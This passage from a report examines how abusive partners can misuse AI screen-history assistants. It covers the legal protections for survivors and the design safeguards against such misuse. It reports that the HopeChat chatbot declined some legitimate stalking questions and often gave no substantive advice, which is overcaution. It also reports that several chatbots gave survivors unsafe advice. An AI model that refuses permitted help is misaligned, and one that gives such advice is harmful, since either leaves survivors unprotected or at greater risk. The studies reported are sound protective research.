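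When the researchers kept AID's three most likely guesses about each action instead of one, the F1 score rose to 0.981 and the false-positive rate fell to 1.6%. A system that only checked whether the owner was using the phone had a false-positive rate of 18.1%.

These are good results for a first test, but precision would be lower in daily life, where risky events are much rarer than in the experiment. If an abuser did something risky in ten of 1,000 periods of phone use, then at the rates in the table, AID would correctly flag about nine of those ten. It would also flag about 69 of the 990 harmless periods, so almost 90% of its flags would be false.

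AID is also much better at detecting that something may be wrong than at identifying what happened. When it classified activity into nine kinds of action, its top prediction was right about 60% of the time. A prediction this uncertain might help a consultant decide what to ask about, but it would be weak evidence in court that a man had read his wife's messages. AID also can't determine whether she gave him permission or was afraid to refuse.

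No survivors took part, for ethical reasons. One expert the researchers consulted called such simulations "quite removed from a real abuser", but accepted that they can show whether detection works. AID also hides from whoever is holding the phone, much as stalkerware does. The researchers therefore want clinic staff to install it and only trusted professionals to read its reports, partly so that an abuser can't force the owner to show them.

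The test provides no evidence about computers. A laptop usually sits still on a table instead of moving in its user's hand like a phone, so a computer version would need other ways to recognise its owner. Typing rhythm is one possibility, but measuring it would add more monitoring to the computer.

### How good online advice is

Prakash and colleagues tested the advice that survivors without access to a clinic may find online by putting questions from forums and earlier research to four chatbots. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) were general-purpose models, while Ruth and Aimee were built for survivors of partner violence.

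Experts rated 268 answers and found 86% of them at least somewhat inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. About 60% of all answers left out a critical safety warning.

Some of the chatbots' errors came from treating the abuser as a stranger. In 19 cases, a chatbot advised securing the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived there or when the concern was spyware. In 21 cases, a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it can't solve, such as spyware or a hijacked account. The chatbots also listed false signs of spyware, including static on calls and pop-up ads. In 80 cases, they did not warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate.

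The researchers had told the general-purpose models to put the survivor's safety first, so a question without that instruction might get a worse answer. On the other hand, each chatbot could reply only once, and a longer conversation might have brought out details that improved its advice.

The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Survivors felt most confident about following Aimee's answers, even though experts rated those answers unsafe most often. Survivors' ratings didn't differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. Only 22 of the answers in that comparison were perfect, so the study could have missed a real difference. Still, a survivor's confidence seems a poor guide to whether advice is safe.

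Many participants saw the danger of retaliation. One said her spouse paid the phone bill, so getting her own plan could start an argument about why she wanted one.

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader comparison of the advice available from Google results, Reddit replies and chatbots. It used 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on Reddit's stalking forum. In September 2025, the researchers collected answers from five chatbots: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another service for survivors.

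The researchers checked the advice for 50 of the questions by hand against reference answers. They called advice "damaging" if it could put someone in more danger or destroy evidence. One example was telling a victim to reset her phone without first considering how the abuser might react.

| Assessment | Relevant web pages (236) | Relevant Reddit threads (30) | Chatbot answers (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
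| Correct and complete | 7.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Correct but incomplete | 48.1% | 63.3% | 44.8% |
| Damaging | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Contradicted the reference answer | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| No useful technical advice | 25.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% |

Chatbots had the highest rates of both complete and damaging answers. The differences in damaging advice are too small to rank the three sources, especially since Reddit's 13.3% is only four of 30 threads. The table counts every chatbot answer but leaves out web pages and threads that didn't address the question. Only 52% of the questions with Reddit replies got a relevant thread, whereas Google's first ten results included at least one relevant page for 91% of all the questions.

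The chatbots built for survivors weren't reliably better. HopeChat gave no substantive technical advice in more than half of its answers, and it declined to answer some questions about stalking that didn't mention domestic violence. Ruth didn't account for risks such as escalation in 44% of its answers.

Experts rated at least 54% of each chatbot's answers unsafe in the first study and 19.6% of all answers damaging in the second. These figures don't show that chatbots improved, because the researchers asked different questions and defined unsafe advice differently. The general-purpose models in both studies are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better. All the answers also date from before Computer History existed, so neither study shows how well a chatbot would advise someone about it.

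Advice about a screen history can be correct and still dangerous. Kaspersky suggests that people with a controlling relative turn off Computer History, but this is sensible only if the relative hasn't started reading it. If the woman at the shared laptop asks a chatbot how to stop the recording, it may give her accurate instructions for turning off the feature and deleting everything. It would be safer if the chatbot first asked whether anyone else uses the computer and whether she is reading its answers there.

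## What the law covers

Entries from a screen history help a survivor in court only if what her partner did was illegal. The company whose product he used may also have broken the law, but different rules apply to companies, so his use of the software can be a crime even if the software itself is legal.

### Intercepting a message as someone sends it

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept another person's communications, including emails and instant messages, and lets victims sue. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a husband's monitoring software in *Luis v. Zang* (2016).

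Joseph Zang of Ohio suspected that his wife Catherine was talking to other men online. In 2009, according to the complaint, he secretly installed a program called WebWatcher on the computer she used. It sent copies of her emails and instant messages to servers belonging to its maker, Awareness Technologies, where he could read them from anywhere. An extra service searched them for keywords and took screenshots of the matches. He then used the messages to get better terms in their divorce. Javier Luis, a Florida man who had exchanged messages with Catherine every day but never met her, sued Zang, Awareness and others. He settled with every defendant except Awareness.

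The Act doesn't say when an interception has to happen. The Sixth Circuit followed other appeals courts in ruling that acquiring a message counts as interception only while the message is "in flight". Once it arrives, it is a stored message, and a different part of federal law applies. Luis's claim survived because he alleged that WebWatcher copied messages as people wrote them and forwarded them immediately. The company advertised monitoring in "near real-time" and a record even of documents that nobody had saved. At that stage the court had to accept Luis's allegations as true, so it decided only that the case could go ahead.

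This timing rule is a serious obstacle for someone whose partner reads her screen history. A man who opens the record on Friday to read what his wife wrote on Tuesday is too late to intercept it. The recording itself comes closer to interception, since an event log can capture text as she types it. But a snapshot of an email open on her screen shows a message that has already arrived.

Consent is another obstacle, because federal law generally allows interception if one party to the conversation has agreed to it, although some states require everyone's agreement. A woman who turned on the assistant for her own work has agreed to have her conversations recorded. If her partner turned it on without telling her, nobody in those conversations agreed, and his position would be much closer to Joseph Zang's.

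Sharing a home is not much of a defence to secret interception. In 1974, one appeals court excused a husband who had tapped the phone in the marital home, but most appeals courts to consider the question since have rejected that exception. Consent given under threat is harder to deal with. It shouldn't count as consent, but a woman who was threatened would have to prove it, and the computer's records would show only that she had accepted the recording.

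### Reading what is already stored

The federal Stored Communications Act protects messages mainly while a service provider holds them. It would normally apply if a man signed in to his wife's webmail without permission, but probably not if he read the same email in a screen snapshot saved on her laptop. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't protect the texts and photos stored on a woman's phone, which someone had taken from her locker.

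The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a better fit, because it prohibits getting information from a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant hadn't broken this law when he took money to search a licence-plate database. He was entitled to use the database, so his bad reason didn't matter. Whether a man breaks this law by spying on his partner therefore depends on whether he was allowed into the part of the computer he searched.

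If a couple share one account and both know the password, a man who uses it to monitor his partner is probably authorized to access it. If she has her own account and he gets in with a PIN he has watched her type, the case against him is much stronger. Separate accounts can therefore matter legally even when they don't keep him out. The case is less clear if she gave him the password when the relationship was good, because he can argue that she never withdrew her permission.

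Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises similar questions. Under the Act, it is an offence to access data on a computer while knowing that one has neither the right to do so nor permission from someone who can give it. A man who bought the laptop and set up its only account would say that he was the one entitled to decide who could access its data. Someone who got the password by threatening his partner might say that she had given permission. Neither the American nor the British law specifies how to treat permission given out of fear.

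### Offences that look at the whole relationship

Some newer offences are about a pattern of behaviour, so it matters less who owned the laptop or when the software copied a message. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

- the accused behaved in a controlling or coercive way repeatedly or continuously;
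- the two people were partners, former partners or relatives;
- the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim;
- the accused knew or ought to have known that it would.

A serious effect means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life. A woman who stops calling her sister because her partner inspects the timeline every night could meet that test. Owning the computer wouldn't help him. Neither would her agreement to leave the recording on, which is part of the evidence against him if she gave it out of fear.

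The offence fits secret surveillance less well. A woman who doesn't know that her partner reads her history may not be alarmed by it or change how she lives. A man who finds the shelter's page and confronts her once has not acted "repeatedly" either, unless the confrontation is part of a longer pattern, as it often is in an abusive relationship. England and Wales also have a stalking offence, and the statute lists monitoring someone's use of the internet or email as an example of stalking.

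EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, comes closer to covering secret recording. It requires member states to make cyberstalking a crime, which it defines as repeatedly or continuously using technology to keep someone under surveillance without their consent. The surveillance must track or monitor the person's movements and activities, but it need only be likely to cause serious harm, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the victim already knew about it and was suffering. The directive's introduction lists stolen passwords and stalkerware among the methods, and notes that offenders often live with the victim.

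Checking a partner's screen history every night seems to fit this definition, but looking once does not. A defendant could argue that he never placed his partner under surveillance, because she turned on the recording herself. The directive also leaves open whether consent given under pressure counts, so national courts may reach different answers. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the offence into their own law. Until then, a victim has to rely on whatever stalking, privacy or computer offences her country already has.

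US federal law also has a stalking offence, which covers a course of conduct that uses the internet or other electronic communications to harass or intimidate someone, if it causes fear of serious injury or substantial emotional distress. In one case reported by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), a man in Maine received 18 months in prison. He had obtained his victim's social media login, but had also posted sexual images of her and contacted her while posing as other people. Someone who only reads a partner's screen history, and never acts on it in a way the partner notices, would be much harder to convict.

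| Law | If the couple shares the computer | If she "agreed" under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| US Wiretap Act | No excuse for secret interception, but reading a saved record usually isn't interception | She would have to show that her consent wasn't voluntary |
| US and British laws on unauthorised access | Weak case if they share one account, stronger if he got into hers | Unclear, because handing over a password looks like permission |
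| Controlling or coercive behaviour (England and Wales) | Makes little difference | Helps the prosecution |
| Cyberstalking under the EU directive | Makes little difference | Depends on how national courts treat consent given out of fear |

The laws that deal best with shared computers and forced consent require a pattern of behavior. To prove that pattern, a survivor needs evidence of what her partner did over weeks or months, which is difficult to collect from a computer they both use.

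### The ban on devices for secret interception

The Wiretap Act also makes it a crime to manufacture, sell, possess or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Because the ban includes possession, it can apply to a buyer. In 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Californian accused of spying on law enforcement pleaded guilty both to interception and to possessing an interception device.

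In *Luis v. Zang*, Awareness had allegedly designed WebWatcher to capture messages secretly and marketed it to suspicious spouses far more than any legitimate use would explain. These allegations were enough to suggest that the company had broken the ban. The majority ruled that a victim can sue a manufacturer that breaks the ban only if the manufacturer also plays an active part in the interception. Awareness allegedly did so by running the servers that received and stored the messages. The dissenting judge would have let victims sue only someone who had personally intercepted, disclosed or used the messages.

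The servers were therefore very important to the result. The law firm Poyner Spruill read the opinion as suggesting that the result might have been different if the records had stayed on the Zangs' own computer.

### The prosecution of pcTattletale's founder

Prosecutors have rarely used the ban against stalkerware companies. Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to one count in January 2026. He was the first stalkerware maker convicted in the United States since the maker of StealthGenie in 2014.

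Homeland Security investigators began looking at more than 100 stalkerware sites in June 2021. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes how they built the case against Fleming. An undercover agent first posed as a marketer who wanted to promote the software, and Fleming sent banners, one of which called it the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to install it on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. Investigators also found in his emails that a customer had worried that her boyfriend would see the purchase on his card statement, and Fleming had told her it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

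The website warned customers not to use the software illegally, but the warning carried little weight against such evidence. Fleming's lawyer told the court that his client hadn't known stalkerware was illegal until his arrest in December 2022. Fleming still kept the business going until the data breach of May 2024.

In April 2026, a judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to supervised release, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. He served no time beyond the one day he had already spent in custody. The ban allows up to five years in prison for each offence, but heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* explains that the sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, given his plea and clean record. No victim submitted a statement about how the software had affected them. Many victims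 may never have found out about it, and the court file doesn't show how hard the government tried to tell them.

Eva Galperin told The Record that the conviction would probably deter stalkerware companies in the United States, but that many operate from abroad. She also said that only a handful of companies had faced consequences. A $5,000 fine seems a weak deterrent for a company that charged $99.99 for a three-device subscription.

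The plea agreement describes software that "covertly created a video" whenever someone used the device, according to CyberScoop. Software that keeps a screen history can therefore fall under the ban if the company designs and sells it for secret use.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices without proving a crime. It has used this power against two stalkerware companies.

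The first was Retina-X, in 2019. It sold three monitoring apps, and customers had to weaken a phone's built-in security to install them. The FTC's settlement allowed Retina-X to sell monitoring apps only if it took steps to make sure customers used them legitimately. Buyers had to state in writing that they would monitor only their own child, an employee, or another adult who had agreed in writing. The app also had to show an icon with its name on the phone, except when a parent installed it for a young child.

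These conditions would have made secret monitoring harder, but an abuser who can force his partner to reveal her PIN can also force her to sign a form.

Two years later, the FTC went further and banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business, the first time it had imposed such a ban. The order also required SpyFone to delete the data it had collected illegally and tell the phones' owners that someone might have been monitoring them. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift or change the order, but it refused in December 2025.

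### Why a general assistant probably falls outside the ban

Recall and Computer History have an obvious legitimate use, are off by default and show an icon while they run. Their makers don't advertise them to people who want to spy on a spouse. These facts would make it very hard to convince a court that either design is "primarily useful" for secret interception, even if some partners use it to spy. The same reasoning applies to phone finders and family locators.

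OpenAI also tells users to get other people's express consent before recording them, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe, if you let it*. This helps OpenAI argue that the product is not meant for secret recording. Fleming's website also carried a warning, but he undermined it in his advertising and emails.

Like WebWatcher and unlike Recall, Computer History logs typing as it happens and sends the log to the servers of its maker, OpenAI. If an abuser set it up without his partner's knowledge, her lawyer might cite *Luis v. Zang* to argue that OpenAI itself had acquired her messages. OpenAI could answer that it believed the user had consented, that it never meant to intercept anything, and that most of the text wasn't being transmitted when it was captured. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

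A small vendor could lose this protection by taking an open-source screen recorder, hiding its icon and selling it as a way to catch a cheating wife. Its position would then be much the same as Fleming's.

### Consumer protection and product liability

A company outside the ban can still face other claims. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A woman whose partner forces her to keep recording can't reasonably avoid the injury, but the benefits to millions of ordinary users would weigh heavily against finding the practice unfair. A deception case would be easier. If a company implied that only the owner could open the record, when anyone with the PIN could, the FTC would have a specific statement to challenge.

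Survivors may also be able to sue over a product's design. In March 2024, in *Hughes v. Apple*, a federal judge in California allowed three people to pursue negligence and product liability claims over AirTags, small trackers made for finding keys and luggage that stalkers misuse. They argued that Apple had released the trackers without adequate protection against stalking. The judge dismissed the other plaintiffs' claims and didn't decide whether the trackers were defective. Still, the ruling means that a company can't always get such a case dismissed early by blaming the stalker.

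New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A claimant would have to prove that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. Causation would be difficult to prove if her partner could have learned the same information from her email.

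### Data protection

European and UK data protection law exempts an individual's purely personal or household activities. Shoosmiths' *A total Recall for data protection* describes the exemption more broadly, stating that the law applies only to processing for work. Someone who records other people's messages on a home laptop for personal use will usually be exempt, and a partner who reads them may claim the same exemption.

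The exemption doesn't cover a company that itself processes the data. OpenAI handles Computer History's event files on its servers, so it has to justify what it collects, keep the data secure and assess the risks. Microsoft's position with Recall is less clear, because the snapshots stay on the user's PC and Microsoft says it can't see them. Shoosmiths doubts that a company bound by these rules could easily show that storing large amounts of other people's data is necessary just to help a forgetful user.

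The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began asking Microsoft about Recall's safeguards within days of the product's announcement. The ICO (2024) said that companies must assess and reduce risks to people's rights before they release a product. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, also contacted the company.

The ICO was still in contact with Microsoft when the company released the redesigned Recall in April 2025. The regulator told the BBC that it had expected Microsoft to be more open with users and not to reuse personal data for other purposes, and that it would act if a company failed to protect people's rights (*Microsoft rolls out AI screenshot tool dubbed 'privacy nightmare'*, 2025). The ICO doesn't appear to have published any finding or penalty over Recall since then. In May 2026, it announced plans for a code of practice on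 AI and separate guidance on AI agents, either of which could cover assistants that record the screen (ICO, 2026).

All three main products reached some European users later than people elsewhere. Microsoft said at the April 2025 release that Recall would come to the EU later that year. Chronicle reached the EU, the UK and Switzerland in June 2026, about two months after its launch elsewhere, according to a changelog entry quoted in *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The delay for Computer History was only a week, and OpenAI gave no reason for it in its release notes. These delays are not evidence that a regulator checked and approved the products. The ICO says it never gives prior approval to any product or service.

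## Design safeguards and what each would prevent

A user's protection from an abusive partner depends largely on what companies choose to build. Designers have had advice on this since at least 2019, mostly for connected household devices such as doorbells, speakers and locks. Much of it also applies to screen histories, but some of it conflicts with what survivors need.

### Principles for designers

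Burne James, Franklin and colleagues (2019), in *Coercive Control Resistant Design*, wrote a guide for developers at the technology company IBM. A year later, IBM's *Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (2020) set out five principles:

- Build diverse design teams, which are more likely to foresee how people will misuse a product.
- Give users simple privacy settings and remind them regularly to review them.
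- Make it obvious who did what and when, so that an abuser can't make someone doubt their own memory.
- Collect and share only the data the product needs.
- Make products easy to understand, so that an abuser gains less power from being the household's technical expert.

IBM's examples are ordinary products. A doorbell app can alert a man when his partner tries to leave the house, and a credit card app can show him everything she buys.

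A screen-history assistant fits poorly with the principle of collecting only necessary data, because it gathers material before anyone knows what will be useful. In its principle about memory, IBM warns that people may start to doubt themselves if someone can remove all evidence of an action, but the woman at the shared laptop needs to erase any trace that she read a shelter's website.

*Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) adapts a standard engineering method to abusive relationships. A company using the method asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the analysis was any good. The paper applies these questions to an imaginary smart lock with two kinds of user. An "Owner" can see when everyone comes and goes and can remove other people's access, while a "Guest" can do neither. The person who installs the lock becomes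 its Owner, and in many households that is the man.

Slupska and Tanczer propose 19 changes to the lock but did not test them. They acknowledge that abusers could exploit some of the changes, so they look for designs that help people experiencing abuse more than they help abusers. They do not expect to remove every weakness.

Ordinary security checklists cover attacks on a system, such as tampering with its data. *Threat Me Right* (2025), by Ivy Turk, Anna Talas and Alice Hutchings, offers a checklist for attacks on people: harassment, access and infiltration, restriction, manipulation, and surveillance. IBM's later list, which Nuttall describes in *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling*, covers an abuser's possible aims: to manipulate, isolate, spy on, undermine, scare or embarrass someone.

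A designer who checked Computer History against IBM's list would soon find harms other than spying. Even with the software working normally, a man could isolate his partner by questioning her about every message to her sister, or undermine her by treating a mistaken summary as proof that she had lied.

### Testing a product for abuse

The eSafety Commissioner explains that an "abusability" test measures how easily someone can misuse a product.

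ETSI's *Implementing Design practices to mitigate consumer IoT-enabled coercive control* (2024), a report from a European standards organisation, describes how to run such a test. The team researches known abuse, writes profiles of typical attackers and targets, and tries the product from both points of view. For a screen history, a tester playing the attacker might try to find out what a partner did last Tuesday. One playing the target would try to find out whether recording is on, who can read the record, and how to stop it without making things worse. ETSI also tells designers to ask whether a safeguard could itself lead to violence or cause someone to lose their home.

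ETSI advises against running these tests with people who may currently be under coercive control, because taking part could endanger them. The eSafety Commissioner wants people who have experienced abuse to help design the solutions. A company could follow both recommendations by working with survivors who have left their abusers, but, like the New York clinic, it would then learn less about living with an abuser.

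Abusability tests have found practical problems. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer analysed 13 connected devices in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (2024) and concluded that manufacturers could reduce misuse with low-cost changes.

In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings gave devices to 25 people in two sessions and asked them to look for abusive uses while thinking aloud. Participants started by exploring the interface in 23 cases, with the device itself in 19, and with an idea of their own in only three. Most of the technical attacks they proposed, such as disabling a device with an electromagnetic pulse, weren't achievable.

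Freed and colleagues described an abuser who can do only what the interface allows. Turk and Hutchings add that the interface can also show him ways to misuse it. Participants in their study were told to look for misuse, so it doesn't show how often real abusers make the same discoveries. Still, it suggests that if an assistant's home page displays yesterday's activity or offers questions about it, a man who picked up the laptop for another reason may start reading.

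The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, expects technology firms to test how new features could be abused before releasing them. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom's guidance suggests working with experts on perpetrators' behaviour and having testers act as attackers. The guidance is for online services such as social media, so it may not cover a feature that keeps its record on a laptop.

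Microsoft's testers tried to break into Recall when the company reviewed its new design in 2024. An abusability test would instead begin with the tester already signed in, as an abusive partner might be.

### What phone makers have achieved

Phones offer the best evidence of what a platform can do about partner surveillance. *Thwart Me If You Can*, a study by University of Florida researchers, examined 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware collected by the Coalition Against Stalkerware up to December 2022. The researchers excluded seven that wouldn't decompile properly and compared the rest with privacy changes up to Android 13, reasoning that if a change had blocked a function, apps written for later versions would no longer have it.

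None of the functions studied had disappeared. Stalkerware developers had noticed the changes but mostly responded with longer instructions for the person installing the app.

| Android's defence | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Permissions that last for one use or expire if the owner ignores the app | Most apps told the installer to choose permanent access |
| Narrower access to phone numbers | 136 of 335 samples written for Android 11 or later still logged calls |
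| An icon that appears when an app takes screenshots | Some instructions explained how to hide it |
| Limits on what apps do in the background | 853 samples came with instructions for exempting the app |
| Location updates only a few times an hour for apps in the background | Made live tracking harder, although apps could still collect locations in batches |

One change did create extra work for abusers, who had to renew permission to stream the phone's screen after every restart. That is a serious obstacle to an abuser if he lives elsewhere, but a minor one if he shares a bedroom with the phone's owner.

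Android's defences mostly rely on the owner refusing a request, but in partner surveillance the abuser can accept it for her. Google can't simply block the accessibility functions that some stalkerware uses, because disabled people need them. The study may be too pessimistic about current phones, since Android 14 and later versions have stricter controls that the researchers expect to make a significant difference. The researchers also relied mainly on reading the apps' code, so they can't be certain every function works in practice.

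Alerts about unwanted trackers warn the victim without her having to configure anything. An iPhone can alert its owner when someone else's AirTag is travelling with her. The eSafety Commissioner reports that the alerts were less reliable on other phones, where they sometimes arrived late, and that Apple and Google have since developed a shared standard for iPhones and Android phones.

These alerts depend on a phone detecting that a tracker registered to someone else keeps moving with the phone's user. They work less well for couples who live together, since a tracker generally doesn't set off an alert while its owner is nearby. When a partner opens a screen history on the user's own laptop with the user's PIN, the laptop has no comparable sign to detect.

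Standards also have no effect on companies that ignore them. In August 2025, sellers on TikTok Shop were advertising GPS trackers as a way to secretly follow a partner, and shop figures showed more than 100,000 sales. Similarly, safeguards in Recall wouldn't stop a small company from selling a screen recorder without them.

Apple's Safety Check, added to iPhones in 2022, helps people cut off access they have already given. A user can review which people and apps receive her information, or use an emergency reset to stop all sharing at once and sign her Apple account out of other devices. A quick-exit button lets her close the screen if someone walks in.

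Apple's Safety Check is a good model for bringing scattered settings together, but it can't change sharing inside other companies' apps. An abusive partner may also notice when a user stops sharing her location. A version for screen histories could show whether recording is on, how far back it goes and which assistant conversations contain parts of it. It should let the user see this without changing anything, because she may decide that stopping the recording is too dangerous.

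### Indicators and reminders

A persistent recording indicator is an icon or light that stays on whenever the assistant is recording. It helps most when an abuser has set up a computer before giving it to his partner, because she can notice the recording. Recall and Computer History already have icons, but a woman who doesn't recognise them won't know what they mean. A short label such as "Saving screen history" would be clearer.

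An abuser could hide the recording indicator or tell his partner that every new computer has one. Hiding it would be harder if the operating system displayed it and offered no way to turn it off. This would be a small inconvenience to other users, although someone giving a presentation might not want the label on a shared screen. It would not stop an abuser from reading a history that his partner already knows about.

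Regular reminders can give more information than an icon can. IBM recommends regular notices about settings that share data, and Slupska and Tanczer propose reminders of which devices and accounts are connected. For Computer History, a monthly message could give the date of the oldest summary and warn that anyone who unlocks the Mac can read it. This would help a woman who turned on the assistant months ago and forgot about it, or one who received a Mac already set up.

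However, if the couple shares an account, her partner could see the reminder first. He might dismiss it before she reads it or learn from it that there is a history to search. The company could reduce that risk by showing the reminder only after a face or fingerprint check, but Computer History has no such check. Frequent reminders would also annoy other users, who would soon dismiss them unread.

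Part of the evidence for both safeguards comes from the Android study, which shows that stalkerware companies try to defeat visible warnings. The study didn't measure how often a warning led someone to discover surveillance.

### A face or fingerprint every time

If Recall required a biometric check and stopped accepting a PIN as a fallback, a man who had only watched his partner type her PIN could no longer open her history. Requiring the same check for Computer History would protect it on an unlocked Mac. Unlike a warning, these changes would block two of the most likely routes to a partner's history, an unlocked computer and a known PIN.

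Removing the PIN fallback achieves very little if the PIN is enough to register a new fingerprint, because an abusive partner could add his own to the account. A stronger design would lock all existing history whenever someone registers a new face or fingerprint, then require a previously registered one to unlock it. Some banking apps already require a fresh login when a phone's fingerprints change.

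Requiring a face or fingerprint scan would not stop an abuser from making a partner look at the camera or putting a sleeping partner's finger on the sensor. Checking for open eyes during a face scan would help protect someone who is asleep, but not someone who is frightened into complying.

The biometric check would also shut out some legitimate users. A person may have no usable fingerprints, be unable to reach the sensor or have difficulty holding their head still for a camera, and others have no working sensor. Disabled people may particularly need help remembering what they were doing, so a company can't treat them as rare exceptions.

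A separate PIN for the history would be a better fallback than the PIN that opens Windows. Her partner would have had fewer chances to see it, because she wouldn't have typed it every time she used the computer. She could also have changed it without locking him out of the laptop, so he would have noticed only when he next tried to open the history. He could still have demanded the new one. A company could let each user choose between a biometric check alone and a biometric check with a separate PIN as a fallback, and warn them about the risks of each.

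This proposal follows from how sign-in works, and how often it would stop an abusive partner in practice is unknown.

### No remote or shared-account access

An assistant can store its history on only one computer, block access to it during remote-control sessions, and leave its contents out of conversations that sync to other devices. These safeguards would prevent a partner from reading the history through a shared ChatGPT account. They would also help a woman who takes her laptop when she leaves, because a former partner who still knew her password couldn't read new entries remotely.

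A safeguard that works only on the laptop wouldn't help a woman who had left it with her partner. She might want to erase the screen history from somewhere else. The company could allow remote deletion but not remote reading, although a partner with access to the account could then destroy evidence from a distance.

Slupska and Tanczer discuss a similar problem with resetting smart locks. They suggest making a reset easy at home but harder from outside, and sending every user a final message when it happens. That message would alert a woman if her abuser reset the lock, but it would also alert him if she did.

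Other users would lose convenience. Someone with a computer at work and another at home couldn't search both histories together, and a person who relies on remote technical support couldn't get help with their history. These losses are moderate compared with the large reduction in what a partner could do after separation. This argument is based on how important remote viewing is in stalkerware, not on a trial with a screen history.

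### Short retention

A short time limit protects someone even if her partner knows every password. Suppose an assistant keeps each entry for *R* days and he looks every *k* days. If she uses the computer about equally every day, the share of her history that he can see is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{k}\right)$$

| How long the assistant keeps entries | He looks every night | He looks once a week | He looks every 30 days |
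|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier example, a two-day limit would have removed Tuesday's entry before her partner looked on Friday. A seven-day limit would not.

A spying partner's simplest response to a retention limit is to check more often or copy what he finds. He could also lengthen the limit to keep existing entries, unless the longer limit applied only to entries saved after the change. The limit must also cover summaries and copies in chats, not just raw events.

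Short retention makes the product less useful to everyone else, including its intended customers, who may want to find a document from last spring. A survivor may also lose evidence before a court hearing, so she would need a safe way to keep selected entries somewhere her partner can't reach.

Shorter retention certainly leaves less history for a partner to see, but its effect on abuse depends on how often partners look. A sensible default might be to keep recordings for a week or two, with longer storage for people who choose it. This would prevent a partner who becomes suspicious in September from looking back at March, but it would not protect against one who checks every night.

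### Leaving out pages where people seek help

An assistant could leave domestic-violence services, legal advice and similar sites out of its record by default. An abusive partner who got into the record, by whatever means, wouldn't find those pages there because the assistant would never have saved them. The Brave browser already has a list of abuse-support sites for a similar purpose.

Unlike a list the user writes, a built-in list reveals nothing about her, since it contains the same sites on everyone's computer. The assistant would also have to avoid displaying a special badge while she was on a listed site.

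The list would miss a small local charity, an email from a lawyer or a conversation with a friend about leaving. A program that judged each page by its meaning could catch more, but it would make mistakes. Suppose it recognised 95% of sensitive pages and its errors were independent. If she viewed 20 such pages, the chance that it saved at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A single page that the filter missed could be enough for a user's partner to learn what she was planning. A filter that sounds accurate may therefore protect her poorly over several weeks, although it would still reduce how much he could read.

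An abusive partner could respond by turning the exclusion off or checking sources it doesn't cover, such as the victim's email. The company could make the exclusion permanent, but then a social worker, lawyer or journalist who writes about abuse couldn't use the assistant to find pages they need at work. An exception for a separate work account would help, as long as a partner couldn't create the same exception in the victim's personal account.

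### Saving only what the user selects

Microsoft's Project Pantheon removes automatic recording. In the version Huculak described in October 2026, users choose which web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio or video to save, and can then search the collection, ask questions about it or have AI summarise it. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Pantheon isn't built into Windows, so people would have to install it from Microsoft's app store.

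If the couple's laptop had Pantheon instead of Recall, the woman could read about the shelter without leaving a record in the assistant. If her partner opened it with her PIN, he would find only what someone had chosen to save. This would protect her on every route unless he forced her to save things or saved them himself from her account.

Selective saving reduces accidental exposure, but she would still need to be careful about what she added. If she used Pantheon to collect screenshots of his threats and letters from her lawyer, he would find the most sensitive material in one place.

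Other users would lose the main benefit of Recall, which is finding things they didn't know they would need. Huculak notes that they would have to remember to save them. This may be especially unhelpful for someone with a poor memory.

Microsoft hasn't announced Pantheon. The company has reportedly considered protecting the collection with encryption, Windows Hello and controls on which apps can read it, but hasn't confirmed any of these for a public release. The tested version could use AI models in the cloud and included a connection that might let other companies' AI tools read saved items. It didn't need the special chip that Recall requires, so it could run on many more household computers.

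Pantheon is still an experiment, and its value against partner surveillance is an inference from what it doesn't record. The inference is strong, though, because a partner can't read entries that were never saved.

### Logs and deletion

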